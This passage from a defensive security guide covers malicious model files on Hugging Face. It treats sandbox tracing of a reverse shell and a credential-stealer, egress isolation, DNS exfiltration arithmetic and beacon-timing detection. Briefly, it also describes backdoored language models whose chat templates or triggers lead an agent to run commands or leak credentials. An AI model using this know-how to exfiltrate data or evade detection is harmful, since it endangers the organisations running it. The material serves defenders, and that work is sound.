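RE-MOAT missed fewer files than ModelShield partly because Digregorio and colleagues had installed every required package by hand. RE-MOAT is also stricter. For example, writing a file to an unusual but harmless place breaks its rules without matching any of ModelShield's patterns.

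### A reverse shell in a fake Qwen2 model

One of the 41 models, a reverse shell, shows why a tracer has to follow child processes. It was presented as a member of Qwen2, a family of language models. Its settings were for a 24-layer model, which should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. Comparing the two sizes would have exposed the model without running it.

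The model had 108 downloads in its three days online. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished. The file used an old PyTorch format that PyTorch could still load but many scanners could not read.

Ali and Case's trace follows the attack through four processes.

| Process | What the trace records | Interpretation |
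|---|---|---|
| First (Python) | Opens the model file and unpacks it into a temporary folder | Normal loading of the old format |
| First (Python) | Reads the system's list of users | A routine lookup by a system library |
| First (Python) | Reads the last 110 bytes, then creates a second process | A REDUCE instruction runs a system command |
| Second | Loads system libraries, then creates a third process | The command starts up |
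| Third | Starts bash, a command-line shell, then creates a fourth process | ModelShield's first match, for an unexpected shell |
| Fourth | Creates a socket and tries to connect to an outside address | ModelShield's second match, for remote control |
| Fourth | Writes two short error messages | The connection probably failed |

The Python process never opened a connection itself. A tracer that watched only this process would have recorded it reading a file and creating a child process, but not the callback. ModelShield linked the fourth process to the model because the tag had passed from each process to the next.

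The trace shows only an attempted connection. The error messages suggest that the attacker never got a working shell in the sandbox, but ModelShield flagged the model based on the attempt alone.

### A model that collected information

The second case came from a repository that appeared to contain LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights that adapts an existing model. When ModelShield loaded the file, code inside it started a shell and ran commands that report the user's name, the machine's name and the operating system version. The code also read the system's list of users and collected environment variables. It then sent the information to four outside addresses over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic.

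A network log would show only encrypted web connections to four addresses. The trace also shows what the process read before it connected, which is much stronger evidence of theft.

Both models read the list of users, the fake Qwen2 model during a routine lookup and this one while collecting data to send away. An alarm for every process that reads this file would therefore flag some harmless models.

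Unlike the reverse shell, this model had already been flagged by Hugging Face's scanners when ModelShield found it. It had no recorded downloads.

### Three network settings for a sandbox

A sandbox can have no network, a simulated network or an open internet connection. An analyst learns different things from a callback depending on whether the callback can reach a server.

If the sandbox has no network, the connection fails, but the trace can still record the attempt. If the code uses a fixed IP address, the analyst learns the address and port. If it uses a domain name, the lookup fails and the code may never reach the connect call. The attacker receives nothing, but the analyst doesn't see what the code would have done after connecting.

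Running the sandbox without a network can also affect detection. ModelShield's key-theft pattern requires the process to send data, which it can't do if the connection fails. Another pattern may still match the attempt. RE-MOAT can raise an alarm earlier because its lists for loading PyTorch and Keras models don't permit a process to create a socket.

In a simulated network, the analyst's own software answers the callback. Sikorski (2014) explains in *Counterfeiting The Pipes With FakeNet 2.0* that malware often needs an IP address, a web page or an image before it will continue. A fake answer can therefore make the malware reveal more of its behavior.

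INetSim is one program for creating such a network. According to Ubuntu's *inetsim.conf*, it can do the following:

- answer every DNS lookup with an IP address that the analyst chooses
- answer web requests with fake files that match the type of file requested
- send connections on unfamiliar ports to a dummy service
- write a summary of the connections when the session ends

FakeNet-NG does a similar job. According to Planet Cybertzar, it can run on the same machine as the suspicious program or on a separate one. Code that uses a fixed IP address skips the DNS lookup, so the analyst also has to redirect traffic by address. INetSim has settings for this.

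Simulated services can be simple. To test reverse shells safely, Nambiar and colleagues ran a stand-in server that let each shell connect, then ended the session by sending an exit command.

Encrypted traffic is harder to simulate. A program that checks certificates will normally reject a fake HTTPS server, so the analyst may see the connection but not the request. The analyst can make the sandbox trust the fake server's certificate, but some programs will still reject it. A fake server also can't supply a program that is stored only on the attacker's server.

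An open connection can retrieve that program, but it also gives the attacker whatever the callback is designed to provide, which could include control of the sandbox. Netresec warns that malware may infect other machines, send spam or take part in attacks that overload websites.

One of the files that Rapid7 found on Hugging Face downloaded a script and ran it. The table shows what each setting would reveal about such a file.

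| Network setting | What the analyst would learn | What the attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | The code tried to make a connection, and possibly its destination | Nothing |
| Simulated | The script's web address, if the request is readable, and how the code handles a fake script | Nothing, if the simulation catches all traffic |
| Open | The real script and what it does, if the attacker's server still supplies it | The time, the sandbox's IP address and anything the code sends |

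Someone who only wants to decide whether to use a model rarely needs an open connection, because a locally stored model's attempt to contact an unfamiliar server is enough reason to reject it until someone can explain the attempt. An open connection is more useful to researchers who want to study the attacker's next step, as JFrog did with its decoy. In that case, the sandbox should contain no real credentials and have no access to the organization's other machines.

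### What a test run can miss

A sandbox shows only what the code did during one run, so it can miss hostile code that runs only when the model receives a particular input. ModelShield reads the model's settings to determine what kind of input the model takes, then generates one, such as a random image or series of tokens. The generated input is unlikely to contain a specific phrase that an attacker has chosen as a trigger.

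Other code waits for a certain date or time. Help Net Security's *Analyze the network behavior of unknown malware samples* explains that INetSim can send a false time to malware that gets the time from a network service, so the analyst can move the clock forward instead of waiting. For code that reads the sandbox's own clock, the analyst would have to change that clock separately. If the code waits longer than the test lasts, the trace will contain nothing suspicious.

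Missing packages can make a malicious model look harmless, because its code may fail before it reaches the callback. Digregorio and colleagues left models that failed this way out of their results. An automated scanner should report them as untested. Installing whatever packages a model requires would let more models run, but an attacker could then make a model require a malicious package.

The operating system matters for the same reason. Both RE-MOAT and ModelShield run on Linux, so neither can show what a Windows program would do. A company whose staff use Windows laptops needs a Windows sandbox as well.

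Code may also check whether it is running in a sandbox and stay inactive if so. RE-MOAT has no specific defense against this. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no publicly shared models that tried to evade sandboxes this way, but attackers have had little reason to while static scanners were the main obstacle.

Ali and Case recommend using static scanners and test runs together, since a static scanner can find code that never runs during a test. Because static scanners raise false alarms, test runs could also help an analyst decide which flagged models to inspect first. Running the 565 models that static scanners flagged in the sample of 10,000 would take about three hours at ModelShield's average speed, while inspecting each one for ten minutes would take about 94 hours. A clean run would not prove that a flagged model was safe, since ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious models.

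Neither system is likely to catch the Mir2k and timdedid attacks. RE-MOAT's lists cover PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow, and ModelShield's supported formats don't include GGUF. Even a Linux sandbox that could load these GGUF files would probably record no callback, because the model only writes text. To observe the attack, an analyst would have to connect the model to an agent with PowerShell access, send the model a message that triggers its template, and trace the agent's commands as well as the model.

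## Blocking outbound traffic and handling an alert

Static scans and sandbox runs both miss some hostile files, so it makes sense to also use egress control, the rules on which connections may leave a machine or network. Egress control can block a callback that nobody has detected. If a machine has no route to the outside, a callback fails whether it starts from a pickle instruction, a graph operation or a flaw in the loader.

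Downloading a model requires a connection, so people usually download it on one machine and load it on another.

### Downloading and loading on separate machines

Convenient functions such as Transformers' from_pretrained download a model and load it in one step, so any hostile code starts on a machine that is online. An organization can split the work into four steps:

1. A download machine fetches a specific version of the repository and never loads it. This machine can reach the hub but holds no valuable credentials.
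2. An isolated machine runs the static scans and the sandbox test.
3. If the model passes, someone copies the files to an internal store and records their hashes.
4. The machine that will use the model fetches the files from the store, checks the hashes and loads the model without internet access.

The US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organizations not to run models "right away in the enterprise environment". Staff should first inspect models, especially those from outside the organization, in a secure development zone and scan them for malicious code. The document also recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, monitoring the network and setting up firewalls with allowlists.

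Newer guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which the NSA and six other agencies co-signed, is less specific about isolation. It recommends storing outside data on dedicated isolated systems until it passes testing, but doesn't repeat this advice for models. For models, it recommends validating them when they are retrieved, keeping a registry of approved versions and testing each new version. Testing each new version would have helped against the Mir2k attack, in which an update added the harmful templates.

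An organization should establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one its publisher released. If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk. A valid signature rules out tampering after the publisher signed the file, but it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

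### Loading without a network

Docker, a program for running containers, can start a container with the setting "--network none". According to Docker's *None network driver*, the container then has only a loopback device, so programs inside it can communicate with each other but not with other machines. The harmless start-up probe that caused ModelTracer's false alarms would still work, but a reverse shell to an outside server would fail.

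The setting doesn't restrict access to files. If the user shares a folder with the container, hostile code may be able to plant a file there for a program outside the container to run later. It is safer to share only the model's folder and make it read-only.

A container with no network can't receive network requests, so this setting suits tests and batch jobs better than a model that serves users. A serving model needs a network that lets requests in and replies out but blocks any new outbound connection.

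Amazon's SageMaker, a cloud service for training and running models, automatically separates downloading a model from loading it. According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), SageMaker's containers can reach the internet by default. If the customer turns on network isolation, the containers cannot make outbound calls to any service, including Amazon's own storage, and receive no AWS credentials. SageMaker still downloads the model and uploads the results from outside the container. Hostile code in the model would therefore have no outside connection and no AWS credentials to steal.

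Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. Red Hat's *Guide to Kubernetes egress network policies* explains that a pod can connect anywhere until an egress policy applies to it, after which it can make only the connections that a policy permits. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, the cluster also needs a network plugin that enforces these policies. Without one, even a strict policy gives no protection. The simplest check is to try a forbidden connection from inside the pod.

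A mistake in a long list of firewall rules can have the same effect. Microsoft gives this as a reason to use the network-isolated version of its Kubernetes service, which blocks all outbound connections.

If an AI agent uses the model, the agent's outbound connections need rules too. Markovic describes a test in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model. When the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, triggering the backdoor leaked the project's credentials. Isolating only the server that holds the model would not stop an agent on another machine from sending data out.

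### Offline settings in the hub library

Hugging Face's offline mode controls only the library's own calls to the hub, so it can't replace network isolation, but it is useful on an isolated machine. Without offline mode, the library's routine version check can take up to ten seconds to time out by default, according to Hugging Face, before the library uses the cached copy. Offline mode skips this check, reads directly from the cache and raises an error if a file is missing.

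By default, the library keeps the user's access token in the same main folder as the cached models. Copying that whole folder to the loading machine can therefore expose the token, so it is better to copy only the model's files. On the download machine, the setting HF_HUB_DISABLE_IMPLICIT_TOKEN stops the library from attaching the token to requests that only read from the hub.

### Why an allowed destination is not always safe

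Some machines need outside connections, which an allowlist can limit to named destinations. An allowlist is stronger than a denylist of known attacker servers because an attacker can easily move to a new server.

Allowlists can be very broad. Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* has 11 entries for Hugging Face alone, although "air-gapped" normally means no outside connection. One entry permits every address under cloudfront.net, which belongs to Amazon's content delivery network. Any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can get an address there. The list also includes an NVIDIA telemetry server.

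An attacker can get around even a short allowlist if they can use one of the permitted sites. In the ARTEX campaign, the attacker uploaded stolen credentials to Hugging Face with their own write token, so removing the victim's token would not have stopped the upload.

An organization could use a proxy that decrypts web traffic and blocks uploads, but a download request can still carry a small secret in its address. The internal store is a better solution because the loading machine can get its models there and doesn't need Hugging Face on its allowlist.

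### How much a name lookup can carry

A firewall may let DNS lookups through even when it blocks other connections to an attacker's server. To allow these lookups, Red Hat's sample "default-deny-all" policy permits traffic to port 53, the standard DNS port, at any IP address. A program could also use this exception to connect directly to an attacker's server on that port.

Limiting the machine to the organization's own DNS server stops it from contacting the attacker's name server directly, but the organization's server will normally still pass lookups on to the attacker's, along with any data in the name.

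*Domain Names* (Mockapetris, 1987) limits these names to 255 bytes in full and 63 characters per label, the part between two dots. The 255 bytes include a length byte before each label and a zero byte at the end. Microsoft's *What is the real maximum length of a DNS name?* gives an example of a 254-character name that Windows rejects, which comes to 256 bytes with the extra bytes included.

Suppose an attacker owns example.com, which takes 13 bytes in this form. That leaves 242 bytes for data and its length bytes. Three full labels take 192 bytes (64 each), and the remaining 50 bytes hold a 49-character label. The name can therefore carry 3 × 63 + 49 = 238 characters of data.

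DNS ignores letter case, so ordinary Base64, which uses both cases, is unsuitable. Base32 uses only 32 different characters, each of which represents 5 bits. The 238 characters hold 1,190 bits, or 148 whole bytes. A 2.6 kB key would therefore need 18 lookups (2,600 ÷ 148 ≈ 17.6). Using two characters in each name to number the pieces would not change this total. If the code put data in only one label per name, it would need 67 lookups.

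| What the attacker wants | Approximate size | Lookups needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-character access key | 40 bytes | 1 |
| An SSH key of the short Ed25519 type | 400 bytes | 3 |
| An SSH key of the longer RSA type | 2.6 kB | 18 |
| A model with 7 billion two-byte weights | 14 GB | 95 million |

At 100 lookups a second, sending the RSA key over DNS would take less than a fifth of a second, and sending the model would take about 11 days. DNS therefore works well for stealing credentials but poorly for stealing a large model.

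A machine that only loads models from an internal store may not need DNS, since an administrator can give it the store's IP address. If it does need DNS, the organization's DNS server should resolve only permitted domains for it.

DNS logs can also reveal this kind of theft. A DNS server keeps recent answers in a cache, so it doesn't have to forward a repeated query. Each piece of stolen data usually makes a new name that isn't in the cache, so the server has to forward the query. The log would then show a series of long, unfamiliar names under the same domain.

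### Detecting a beacon from its timing

A beacon may still get out through an allowed destination or from a laptop with few restrictions. Encryption usually hides the beacon's contents but leaves its timing visible.

Suppose a program reports in every 300 seconds on average, and each interval varies uniformly by up to 10% either way. The intervals then range from 270 to 330 seconds. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, so here it is 60/√12, or about 17 seconds. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is about 0.06.

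If requests instead occur at random times at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the standard deviation of the intervals equals their mean, so the ratio is 1. The table shows how the ratio changes as a beacon's timing becomes less regular.

| Timing, with a mean of 300 seconds | Standard deviation in seconds | Ratio to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly regular | 0 | 0 |
| Varies by up to 10% | 17 | 0.06 |
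| Varies by up to 50% | 87 | 0.29 |
| Varies by up to 100% | 173 | 0.58 |
| Random (Poisson) | 300 | 1 |

A low ratio therefore suggests that a program is running on a schedule. But one interruption can hide the pattern. If a laptop sleeps for eight hours in the middle of 99 intervals of about 300 seconds, the mean rises to 585 seconds and the ratio to about 4.8. A detector should set such gaps aside or use a measure less affected by extreme values.

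Timing can't reveal a program that makes a single callback, such as one that steals a token in one request and then stops, because there is no interval to measure. Two callbacks give only one interval, which is not enough to show a pattern. Even the hourly beacon in the earlier GPU-server example would produce only 24 connections a day.

Many harmless programs also connect at regular intervals. *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity*, a rule from the software company Elastic, excludes 38 process names, including the Linux update tools apt, yum and dnf and the updater for Microsoft Teams. Elastic rates alerts from both this rule and a stricter version, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence*, as low severity, and warns that backups and monitoring tools can trigger the stricter one.

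These exclusions can hide malicious traffic. The 38 names include curl.exe, a general-purpose download tool that an attacker could also use. For the stricter rule, Elastic suggests excluding trusted domains and content delivery networks. An organization that followed this suggestion by excluding Hugging Face and Cloudflare could miss traffic like that in the ARTEX and Rapid7 cases. A narrower exception would cover one program contacting one destination, such as apt contacting the organization's update server.

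A machine isolated for loading model files should make no outside connections, so even one blocked attempt justifies an investigation.

### What to do after an alert

An alert may come from a scanner that finds an address in a model file, a sandbox that records an attempted connection, or a firewall that blocks one. If nobody has loaded the file outside a sandbox, the first four steps below are usually enough to decide whether to use it.

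1. Locate the reference. Record which file it is in, and which field, tensor or instruction contains it.
2. Work out whether the loader or another program can reach it. The other program might be a framework, an XML parser or an agent that acts on the model's answers.
3. Inspect the adjacent calls to see which function receives the address and what else the file passes to that function.
4. Run the file in a sandbox with no network and no real credentials, and compare its behavior with that of a harmless model of the same type.
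5. Search the network logs for the destination, starting from the first time anyone loaded the file.
6. Replace any credentials that the code could have read.

If someone has already loaded a suspicious file on a machine with real credentials, the order should change. For a suspected beacon, Elastic advises disconnecting the machine from the network first. The organization should then cancel the exposed credentials without waiting for the sandbox test, and keep the new ones off the affected machine because a beacon that is still running could steal them too.

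The log search should cover other machines, since several people may have loaded the same file. It should include DNS logs, which can show a lookup even when the firewall blocked the connection that followed. If the logs don't go back far enough, finding nothing in them doesn't rule out a callback.

Deleting the model doesn't remove a program it installed or a login key it added. Elastic recommends restoring the machine from a known good backup, which here means one made before the file was loaded.

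Scanners can add confusing traffic during an investigation. For example, ModelAudit's telemetry may add an outbound connection to the logs if the machine is online. According to ModelAudit's PyPI page, the telemetry doesn't include the model's contents, and setting PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY to 1 turns it off. It is also safer not to use ModelAudit's "--trust-loaders" option on a suspicious file, because it lets the tool's metadata command load model content.

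### Three alerts

Suppose a scanner reports a complete web address in a GGUF file, and the investigator finds it in the metadata field for the licence link. The loader doesn't open addresses in this field, so if the link leads to the expected licence, the investigator can close the alert at the second step. Any exception should apply only to this field in this version of the file, not to the domain everywhere, because the same domain would need another check if it appeared in a chat template.

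The second alert is for "http" in a language model's vocabulary. This text has no server name, so a program has nothing to contact. The investigator can close this alert too, after checking that the match is only a fragment. A complete, unfamiliar address would be a reason to compare the vocabulary with the original developer's version.

The third alert is for an address in the data.pkl entry of a PyTorch file. This entry is a pickle, so the investigator has to check what its instructions do with the address. If they only store it in a dictionary of training settings, under a name such as "dataset_source", the address is probably harmless. In this file, a REDUCE instruction passes it to a function that opens a network connection. That is enough to reject the file, and a sandbox run can show what else it does.

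An engineer had already loaded the file on the company's GPU server at 10:02, with weights-only loading turned off. The firewall log shows a blocked connection at that time, and the DNS log shows a lookup one second earlier for a name of more than 200 random-looking characters. The name was long enough to carry the server's cloud token, so the company should cancel the token even though the firewall blocked the connection.
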